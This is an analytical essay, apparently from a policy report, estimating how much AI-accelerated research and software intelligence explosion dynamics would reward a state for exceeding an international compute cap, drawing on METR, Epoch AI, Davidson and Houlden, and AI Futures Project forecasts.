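A company's AI can do a quarter of the work, and the company's progress can have doubled, while the AI still fails at research when left alone, because these are measurements of different things. Task speed is how much faster people finish a particular job with AI. The share of work is how much of the job AI does without close direction. The research speed-up is how much faster algorithms improve as a result, and it is usually much smaller than the gain in task speed.

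Amdahl's law shows why. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half reading, planning and interpreting results. AI makes the coding eight times faster and doesn't help with anything else. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 2.5, but the other 20 hours remain, so the week's work now takes 22.5 hours. The researcher is 40 / 22.5 = 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

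1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast. The need to run experiments reduces the gain further. Under Greenblatt's formula, with a fixed stock of chips, researchers who work 1.8 times as fast improve algorithms 1.8^0.55 = 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold gain in task speed therefore speeds up algorithmic progress by 40 percent.

The same formula implies that researchers would be 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast if AI did 26 percent of the work in no human time and helped with nothing else. The real gain at Anthropic should be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining 74 percent. It also depends on what counts as work. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. A company could be close to 5 on many of these tasks while the most valuable ones stayed near 0.

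The factor of eight is close to a real figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the increase implies for research as a whole, and points out that Amdahl's law can't be exactly right here (Kwa 2026). If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and researchers had spent half their time coding, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, including their output of code. They wrote eight times as much code, so they must be using it in place of other kinds of work, for instance by running another analysis instead of thinking longer about which one to run.

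Kwa therefore uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, which allows some substitution. By this formula, researchers are 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as productive, which Greenblatt's formula converts into a research speed-up of 1.8. The estimate hardly changes when Kwa assumes that code is an easier or harder substitute for other work. It is more sensitive to code quality. AI tends to write more lines for the same job, and correcting for that could lower the productivity gain to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

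### A smooth rise

A cheating state's advantage over rivals with AI researchers of their own depends on how much a slightly better model adds.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, comes closest to measuring how much AI now speeds up AI research. METR randomly assigned people to use Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, two Anthropic models released about four months apart. Each person had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

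Exceeding the compute cap by 50 percent gives about 1.2 months of progress at present rates. If the gain builds up evenly, the cheating party's researchers would be 1.8^(1.2/4) = 1.2 times as fast as their rivals, which means 10 percent faster algorithmic progress under Greenblatt's formula. This estimate is probably too high, because it treats all research like making a script run faster. AI is best at that kind of task, since anyone can check the result by timing it.

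The same calculation can be applied to other records of improvement over time. According to Kwa, code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. By his formula, this made researchers 1.8 times as productive as they had been two quarters earlier. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The steepest rise would be fourfold in about five months, from Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring to Cotra's estimate of 10 for the autumn, though much of that difference may come from their methods.

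| Evidence | Gain for researchers | Faster progress, 1.5 times the compute | Faster progress, 2 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | 1.5 times in 12 months | 2% | 4% |
| Code output at Anthropic | 1.8 times in 6 months | 7% | 12% |
| METR's pilot | 1.8 times in 4 months | 10% | 19% |
| Kwa's estimate, then Cotra's | 4 times in 5 months | 21% | 38% |

These rough numbers give an idea of the scale. In the first three rows, a state with 1.5 times its rivals' compute does research 2 to 10 percent faster. If it kept up a 10 percent advantage for a year, it would gain another five weeks, doubling its original lead. With a 2 percent advantage, it would gain one week.

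The fourth row can't be dismissed, since Davidson also reads METR's assessment as showing that a moderate rise in capability brought a big rise in research labour. A pace 21 percent faster than its rivals' would give the cheat eleven extra weeks of progress in a year. But if doubling the pace of progress takes ten times the labour, as Cotra estimates, each further gain in labour speeds up progress less than Greenblatt's formula assumes.

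The cheating state's lead of about 1.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be hard to detect. On LessWrong, dprkay's Shortform (2026) reports gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the index between models that appear to be two versions of the same pretrained model. If the two scales are comparable, a state could gain as much from another round of post-training as from breaking the treaty.

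### A threshold

The calculations above assume that a small gain in capability always brings a small gain in speed. The cheat would do much better if AI could take over research entirely at some level of capability and only the cheat had reached that level.

Such a threshold can come from Amdahl's law, without a sudden jump in what models can do. If AI does a share f of the work without taking any human time, and people do the rest at their old speed, research labour becomes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. Suppose the share rises by five percentage points a month, the average rate during Anthropic's rise from 1 to 26 percent. A 50 percent overrun then puts the cheat about six percentage points ahead.

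| Share of work done by rivals' AI | Share done by the cheat's AI | Rivals' speed | Cheat's speed | Cheat's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 32% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 times |
| 60% | 66% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 86% | 5.0 | 7.1 | 1.4 times |
| 92% | 98% | 12.5 | 50 | 4 times |

The same six points give an advantage of 9 percent at today's level of automation and a factor of four near full automation, where they remove three-quarters of the work that people still have to do. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, the cheat's algorithms would improve only about twice as fast as the rivals', but that is still a far bigger advantage than any in the smooth case. The advantage would also be brief unless the cheat used it to pull away. At today's pace, the rivals would reach 98 percent automation about five weeks later, or nine weeks later with compute frozen.

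An overrun that hardly matters in 2026 could therefore matter a lot once AI does nearly all of the research. Nobody knows how close that is. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

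There is some evidence of jumps in progress. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. When he includes the company's unreleased models, progress has clearly become faster as well. dprkay gets a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A state that broke a compute cap might hope for such a jump from a bigger family of models. But moving to a new family probably takes a much larger increase in compute than 50 percent, and Mythos did not automate Anthropic's research.

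Some of the jump from 1 to 26 percent may come from how tasks are counted. A task counts only if AI can do it under high-level supervision. If people used to step in ten times during a task and now step in once, the task can go from uncounted to counted, even though AI was already doing most of it. The pace of progress rose much less over the same period. In April Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling, and by August its private estimate was just under a factor of two.

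So far, the evidence favours a smooth rise. AI has sped up research considerably while still failing at research on its own. METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility in its February risk report. But all the evidence comes from the early part of the curve, where even the threshold model predicts small differences.

The size of the cheat's advantage in research labour depends on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks. If AI's share of the work keeps growing by five percentage points a month until AI does all of it, the cheat gets its fourfold advantage. But the remaining tasks may well be the hardest, such as open-ended research, at which agents did badly in tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues. If the share is growing by only one point a month when the rivals reach 92 percent, the cheat is at about 93 percent and has 1.2 times their research labour rather than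 4 times.

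## The feedback loop within one project

Once AI does all of a project's research, every improvement in its software gives the project more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### The growth equation

Economists have long used a simple equation for growth that comes from research. Let S be software efficiency, here meaning how much research AI can do per unit of compute. Let C be the project's compute, which a cap would hold fixed. The project's research labour is then S × C, and software efficiency grows at the rate

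(dS/dt) / S = a (S × C)^λ S^(−β)

The left-hand side is a growth rate, so a value of 0.1 per month would mean growth of 10 percent per month. The constant a sets the initial growth rate.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips, so λ is lower. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a value of 0.3, at which doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 23 percent faster.

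The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.25, a given team of researchers makes progress 16 percent more slowly each time software efficiency doubles.

S appears twice on the right-hand side because better software supplies more researchers but also leaves them with harder problems. Collecting the two terms turns the growth rate into

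a C^λ S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as S rises if λ is bigger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The returns to software research, r, are λ / β, so the dividing line is r = 1. When research input grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at r times that rate, so r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is 1.2. Each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 23 percent through extra labour and lowers it by 16 percent through harder ideas, for a net gain of 3.5 percent.

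Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling takes eleven days. The table applies the equation from there, with λ at 0.3 and no upper limit on software. They count 24 doublings as three years of AI progress at its recent pace.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First 10 doublings | First 24 doublings |
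|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 22 months | 152 years |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 4.8 months | 17 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 3.8 months | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 3.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2.1 months | 2.6 months |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. At r = 1.2, that time is eleven months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before then.

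For the first few doublings, the loop's initial speed matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. At r = 0.8, the loop is dying out, but the project still gets three years of progress in 17 months.

### How fast the loop starts

The eightfold initial speed-up is a guess about a system that doesn't exist yet. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but the same number of chips.

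By Davidson and Houlden's formula, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times faster. Thinking 30 times faster has a larger effect, 30^0.5 = 5.5, because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate its own work. Together these give a factor of 15. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a factor of 10 when asked about the total, and 28 when asked about each source of speed-up in turn. Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower factor of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker systems will already have made some of the easy gains.

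The choice matters a great deal. In their model, starting twice as fast makes the entire explosion happen twice as fast.

### Where the estimates of r come from

AI has never done all of its own research, so the estimates of r come from fields where people did the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports estimates for five kinds of software.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a public network, which keeps a daily record of how much testing they did and how much stronger the program became. Epoch AI's researchers converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They estimated r at 0.83, just below the threshold of 1, but with a standard error of 0.15 they can't rule out a value above 1.

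The estimates for the other fields use only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of the people publishing papers. Each estimate therefore combines a very broad prior guess with a single data point.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
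| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

For the American economy as a whole, the estimates are only 0.25 to 0.32. If AI research turned out to be like research in general, the loop would die out almost at once.

The choice of method can affect the estimate of r as much as the choice of field. For Stockfish, a shortcut that divides the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by the growth rate of testing, the measure of research (23 percent a year), gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value from the full analysis. None of the estimates measures exactly what the loop depends on, which is how much research a trained system can do. The vision estimate, for instance, is about the compute needed to train a system.

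In Forethought's earlier paper, Eth and Davidson relied heavily on these figures to argue that r could well be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden start from the same figures and adjust the vision estimate in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
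| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Some of the easy ideas run out before full automation | 1.2 |

They put the true value between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either way, and estimate a probability of about 60 percent that progress will accelerate. That probability follows almost entirely from the width of the range. If the value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58 percent chance of being above 1.

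The steps themselves are shaky. The first doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final estimate of r would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden call the vision data the best available, but Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess data, and starting from that would give about 0.7. An appendix to Davidson and Houlden's paper counts only efficiency gains, not capability gains, and still gets an r of 1 to 2. However, it doesn't apply the three downward adjustments, which would lower the range to 0.3 to 0.6.

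### How much credit the chips deserve

The most serious disagreement is about the step from 4 to 3. The number of chips available for experiments grew along with the number of AI researchers. An estimate that compares software progress with the number of researchers therefore attributes to the researchers some progress that was due to the additional chips.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a critique of these estimates, tries to separate the two. Its rough figures for an AI laboratory have software efficiency growing threefold a year, research labour 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold, with compute responsible for two-thirds of the contribution to research. In logarithms, total research input grows by

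2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15

a year, while software grows by 1.1. The returns to both inputs together are therefore about 1. If chips stop growing, only the labour third is left, and r falls to roughly 0.3. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter for the same reason.

They defend the smaller reduction by pointing out that the most important experiments are nearly as big as the best models of the day. Frontier models have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories haven't been able to run more of these experiments. Post-training experiments also need less compute. Epoch AI is more cautious because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. It suspects that new chips make new algorithms possible, in which case software might not improve much without them.

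More historical data probably won't settle this, because the number of researchers and the number of chips grew together. The critique proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. It also proposes measuring how much of the gain attributed to software comes from better data.

### Faster progress without the loop

Until AI does all the research, labour isn't simply S × C, and the pace can rise just because AI keeps taking over more tasks, even if r is 0.5. This effect ends when no tasks are left to take over.

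A one-off boost to research productivity also speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose research labour is growing steadily and AI makes every researcher permanently twice as productive. The researchers reach the harder ideas sooner, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. Software ends up 2^r times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, or 2.3 times at r = 1.2. This gain lasts, but it doesn't compound unless better software keeps adding labour.

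Forecasters have made mistakes in modeling this feedback loop. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, came with a model of when AI would automate coding. The AI Futures Project, which made the model, later found that it treated a doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of growth. It also had a bug that overstated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. In the project's replacement, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), early automation has a smaller effect, which moves the predicted date for automated coding about two years later.

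Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model in which AI helps a little at first and steadily more over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 percent, although gradual automation might be expected to lower it. They attribute the rise to the inputs they changed. They raised the central value of r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limit on software further away, because this version begins earlier, when more easy ideas are left.

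### The ceiling on software

Software efficiency has a limit, because a given capability needs some minimum amount of compute however good the software is. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

They compare AI with people to guess how far away the limit is. They suppose training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 FLOP. A human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. If the AI is about as good as a human expert, its training is ten thousand times less efficient than human learning.

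Human learning isn't the limit either. By the standards of AI training, a brain gets far too little data for its size, and Davidson and Houlden think correcting this could improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. A machine learning expert also spends most of their life on other things. Unlike computers, brains have to use slow signals and adjust each connection using only local information. Multiplying guesses like these gives 4 to 14 further orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They cut the top of that range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

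They estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that starts the explosion. The gains measured so far are much smaller. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it has no examples of much bigger gains over any period.

The ceiling slows progress long before software reaches it. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 once software has improved about 70-fold. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last, though progress is still far faster than today's.

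The range for the ceiling came from interviews with people about possible gains, and others reviewed the results. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, while other critics think the limit could be much further away than 16 orders of magnitude. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation shows, which would mean a higher chance of a dramatic explosion.

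The figure for human learning happens to equal the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues suggest for a single training run. To train the AI that starts the loop without exceeding that limit, a state would need software ten thousand times as efficient as Davidson and Houlden assume. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, reaching that level would take four more years. Exceeding the limit by 50 percent would save about two months.

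### The time it takes to train each new model

A better training method is of limited use until a project trains a model with it. If training takes four months and methods improve eight times faster than they used to, each new model is badly out of date by the time it is finished.

The project can shorten its training runs, but on the same chips a run half as long uses half as much compute. The project therefore needs one doubling of software efficiency just to train the same model in half the time, and that doubling doesn't make the model better. Davidson and Houlden assume that training time has to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. If software efficiency would otherwise have had to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times.

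The effect on their results is small. The chance of three years' progress in one year goes from 56 to 57 percent, and the chance of ten years' progress from 17 to 19 percent. One reason is that progress near r = 1 accelerates so slowly that training rarely has to get shorter. At r = 1.2, the pace doubles only after 20 doublings of software, or 21 with shorter training. Another reason is that when progress slows, the project can let its training runs get longer again, which partly offsets the slowdown.

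This assumes the project can keep reducing training time indefinitely. That may be reasonable for a reduction from four months to two weeks. Davidson and Houlden's model doesn't describe how AI would find better methods or prepare better data, so it can't show whether every step could be shortened.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The *AI Futures Model* follows a company from today's partly automated research to superintelligence. It also includes growth in the company's compute, which Davidson and Houlden leave out.

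The simulation starts by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, until it reaches an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff. Faster coding lets the company run experiments sooner, but people still decide which ones are worth running. The AI then improves at picking research directions and learning from experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Once it matches the best human researcher at this, the company no longer needs human researchers.

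By then the company has plenty of labour and too few chips for experiments, so writing code still faster hardly helps. Further progress depends mainly on getting more out of each experiment. The forecasters therefore ask whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate. Their answer combines the following:

- how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a typical one
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
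- how quickly ideas get harder to find

In the median case, a small compute advantage could not compound through feedback within one project, because each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of the simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 percent they shorten at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

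The AI Futures Project puts the chance of acceleration on fixed chips at 38 percent, and Davidson and Houlden put it at about 60 percent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one group counts doublings of research speed and the other counts doublings of software. The AI Futures Project considers its own approach more natural. It objects that Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement, including smarter AI, into an equivalent number of extra workers, and that they correct r by hand for effects that a fuller model would produce by itself. Davidson and Houlden themselves call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

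The newer model also depends on guesses. Its takeoffs are slower than those in *AI 2027* mainly because of the speed at which AI gains taste, which the forecasters estimated from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various other skills. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the coding part. A single setting, for whether longer tasks get easier or harder to master, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and the note argues that the underlying measurements are too poorly defined to determine that setting. The note favours using estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had already written that he would prefer to extrapolate such a trend if someone had measured it every six months. METR's simpler model doesn't predict what follows full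 automation, because it doesn't separate taste from coding.

### How long a takeoff would last

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people. Every forecast here assumes no treaty is in force.

Davidson and Houlden give these chances for a project whose chips stay fixed:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
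| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years' progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. This time the increase would start from AI that already matches human researchers. The calculation assumes that the company never pauses for people to understand what the AI has done or to check that it is safe.

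The forecast behind *AI 2027* was more aggressive, with AI going from superhuman coding to superhuman research in eight months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 percent chance of a faster transition.

With Eli Lifland's settings, the *AI Futures Model* gives a 26 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 percent within three years. Lifland's own forecasts are 30 and 60 percent. His three-year forecast is much higher than the model's largely because AI might also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. In some simulations, the acceleration fades and the company reaches superintelligence only when it gets more compute.

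A treaty would restrict those sources of speed. If the cap held, a fizzled explosion couldn't restart with new chips, and better chip factories wouldn't help a project that couldn't use their output. Lifland's 60 percent is therefore too high for a state that keeps to the cap, or for one that exceeds it by half and then stays at that level. Davidson and Houlden's figures fit a capped project better because they already assume fixed compute, although they depend on a higher estimate of r.

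The forecasters now expect the loop to start sooner. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The project's next update shortened the timelines slightly further. In the December model, early automation tends to go with fast takeoff, because the same settings make AI more useful both before and after people stop doing the research. Doublings shorten as quickly as in *AI 2027* in 35 percent of the simulations that reach superhuman coding in 2027, twice the share among all simulations.

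Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right. Part of him expects the opposite, that a later takeoff would be extremely fast because so many chips would have piled up by then. This is Davidson's worry about dry tinder, and it would apply under a treaty that let states keep buying chips.

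## Two projects with unequal compute

AI executives sometimes assume that a lead in AI research will last. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Amodei as saying that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". We can test this by applying the growth equation for one project to two projects and comparing them. Suppose a cheating state and its rival both run the research loop, each on a fixed stock of chips, and neither learns from the other. Real rivals copy each other, which shortens leads, so this setup favours the cheating state.

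### A head start on equal chips

Suppose the state breaks the cap only once, to train one oversized model. It starts the loop four months before its rival, but from then on the two have equal research compute. A twofold overrun gives a lead of roughly four months when compute is frozen and algorithms improve tenfold a year.

With compute fixed, a project's speed depends only on how good its software already is. A rival four months behind advances from each level exactly as fast as the leader did, so it stays four months behind however much the loop accelerates.

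The capability gap can still change. Because the rival is always where the leader was four months ago, the gap at any moment is whatever the leader has achieved in the last four months. If the leader is accelerating, that amount grows. To put numbers on it, write the growth rate as g (S/S₀)^(λ − β), where g is the initial growth rate and S₀ the initial level of software. The solution is

S/S₀ = (1 − (λ − β) g t)^(−1/(λ − β))

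For illustration, let λ be 0.7, β be 0.5 and g be 2 per year, so that software at first doubles about every four months. Then r is 1.4 and S/S₀ = (1 − 0.4t)^(−5). Raising β to 0.9 lowers r to 0.78 and changes S/S₀ to (1 + 0.4t)^5.

| Time since the leader started | Leader's software, r = 1.4 | Rival's software, r = 1.4 | Ratio, r = 1.4 | Ratio, r = 1 | Ratio, r = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
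| 1 year | 12.9 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 3,125 | 243 | 12.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The rival is four months behind in every row and column. The gap widens if r is above 1 and narrows if r is below 1.

Kokotajlo found this flaw in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his toy model, a project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has. If everyone hoards their ideas, the leader's surplus keeps growing, but its lead in time doesn't. He compares this to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. His model corresponds to r = 1, where the ratio between the projects also stays the same.

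Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but in its model too, the smaller economies follow the same path as the largest, only later. It considers economies in which AI does most of the work, so that output buys more labour, which produces more output. An economy's size after t years is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its initial size and k is a constant, and the largest economy eventually produces over 99 percent of the world's output. Take two economies of size 2 and size 1, with k = 0.05 a year. The larger is twice the size of the smaller at first, 3 times after five years and 11 times after nine. The larger reaches size 20 in year nine and the smaller in year nineteen, so the smaller is still ten years behind, as it was at the start.

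The constant time lead doesn't depend on this equation. Long training runs, gradual automation or a ceiling on software would slow both projects at the same points in their progress. The lead changes only if something makes a project's speed depend on the date. If chip stocks were growing, for instance, the rival would go through each stage with more chips than the leader had at that stage, and the lead would shrink. A cap that holds prevents this, which is another way a treaty preserves leads.

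A ceiling on software also makes the capability gap temporary. Suppose software in the r = 1.4 example can't improve more than ten-millionfold. The leader reaches that ceiling after 2.4 years, when its software is about 1,600 times as good as the rival's, and the rival reaches it four months later. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson likewise argues that countries without leading AI will get roughly equal AI once the explosion ends. Kokotajlo replies that the leader may by then have used its AI to build an industrial base that nobody can catch up with.

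### An advantage in chips that lasts

A state that keeps exceeding a cap on total research compute can improve its software faster than its rival. Let ρ be the ratio of its research compute to its rival's. Compute enters the growth equation as C^λ, so at any given level of software the cheating state progresses ρ^λ times as fast, and the rival takes ρ^λ times as long to get from one level to another.

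With ρ = 1.5 and λ = 0.7, the rival's run takes 1.33 times as long as the leader's. In the example with r = 1.4, the leader's run lasts at most 2.5 years, when the formula reaches infinity, and the rival's lasts 3.3 years. If the leader also started four months early, its lead by the end is 4 + 0.33 × 30 = 14 months. After two years, its software is about 96 times as good as the rival's, compared with 12.9 times if the two had equal chips.

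A lasting compute advantage makes the time lead grow because the rival goes through the same stages more slowly, not because of the feedback loop. The Metaculus essay *Hyperbolic takeoff* separates a rate parameter, which only sets the time scale, from an exponent that controls how sharply growth accelerates. Extra chips change only the rate parameter.

A race produces the same time lead even when progress does not speed up later work. *To regulate or not* (2019) models such a race. Developers have to complete a fixed number of steps, and those who ignore safety complete each step faster by a constant factor. A developer who is 1.33 times as fast finishes in three-quarters of the time, as the cheat does.

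What the feedback does determine is how large a capability gap the extra chips produce. If r is below 1, the ratio between the two projects' software eventually settles at

ρ^(r / (1 − r))

If a cheating project has 50% more chips (ρ = 1.5), the ratio of its software level to the other project's settles at 1.3 for r = 0.4, 1.5 for r = 0.5 and 5 for r = 0.8. Its software would end up moderately better, and its relative lead would then stop growing. If r is above 1, the ratio keeps growing until software nears its ceiling.

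This section uses 0.7 for λ rather than Davidson and Houlden's 0.3, because their value describes what happens when more AI researchers share the same chips for experiments. A state with more chips can run more experiments as well as more researchers, so the exponent on compute should be higher. In Greenblatt's formula, the exponents on labour and experiments add up to 1, so if the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to chips, 50 percent more chips means 50 percent faster progress. The table shows how many months a lasting margin adds to the cheat's lead while the cheat completes a 30-month run.

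| Exponent on compute | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 months | 3.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 0.7 | 2.1 months | 9.8 months | 18.7 months |
| 1 | 3.0 months | 15.0 months | 30.0 months |

Over two and a half years, a 10 percent compute overrun adds at most three months of progress, while a twofold overrun could add two and a half years.

These margins are small compared with those that exist without a treaty. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects that by 2030 the United States will have between 3 and 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms can use, depending on export controls and on how many chips China makes. With an exponent of 0.7, a run that takes the United States 2.5 years would take China 5.4 years at the low end of that range and 18 at the high end. If the two countries agreed to equal caps and one cheated by 50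 percent, the gap between them would still be much smaller. The United States would give up far more by accepting an equal cap than it would lose if China then exceeded the cap by that much.

### Small projects and head starts

Suppose a hidden project has 1 percent of the compute in the example. With an exponent of 0.7, it runs 100^0.7, or about 25, times slower, so a 2.5-year run takes 63 years. With an exponent of 0.3, it runs about 4 times slower, and the same run takes ten years. Unless the project can draw on other projects' work, it cannot keep up with rivals that run the loop openly.

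A head start doesn't help a small project for long. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo imagines that Israel has 5 percent of the world's compute and a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion, while the United States has more than ten times as much compute. He then withdraws the example because the United States would catch up quickly. Under the equation, with ten times the compute and an exponent of 0.7, the United States moves five times as fast and passes Israel six weeks after starting its own loop.

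A cheating state's rivals could gain a compute advantage of their own by pooling their research. Forethought points out that countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest if the rest trade with each other. Suppose the cheating state has 1.5 times the compute of each of three rivals. If the three pool their research, they have twice its compute and move 1.6 times as fast. If it had a four-month head start, they catch up a little over ten months after it begins. So if the rivals cooperate, the cheating state's share of total compute matters more than its margin over each rival.

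### The speed of the loop

The examples so far start at a growth rate of 2 a year, which is slower than Davidson and Houlden's estimate of today's pace. Their loop starts at eight times today's pace, with a range of 2 to 32 times. The starting pace affects the value of a lead far more than any other assumption.

Suppose a state exceeds the cap by 50 percent once, and its AI takes over all research five weeks before its rival's does, or nine weeks before if compute is frozen. The table shows how much better the state's software is on the day the rival's AI takes over. In these estimates, r starts at 1.2 and falls as software approaches a ceiling eleven orders of magnitude away.

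| Speed-up from full automation | Gap after a 5-week lead | Gap after a 9-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 8 times | 9 times | 60 times |
| 32 times | 8,000 times | 800,000 times |

This is the strongest version of the compounding argument. In the middle row, a state that once used 1.5 times the permitted compute has software 9 or 60 times as good as its rival's, although its lead in time hasn't grown. Nearly all of the widening comes from the jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and very little from acceleration afterwards. With an eightfold speed-up and a five-week lead, raising r from 0.4 to 3.6, its whole plausible range, only widens the gap from about 4 times to about 17 times.

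But r does affect how long the gap lasts. If r is 0.4, the fourfold gap shrinks to about 1.2 times within a year. If r is well above 1, the gap keeps growing as long as software is far from its limit.

Gradual automation wouldn't remove the effect. Once the leader has been at full speed for five weeks, its gap is five weeks of full-speed progress, whatever happened before. Gradual automation would only make the gap open slowly enough for others to anticipate it.

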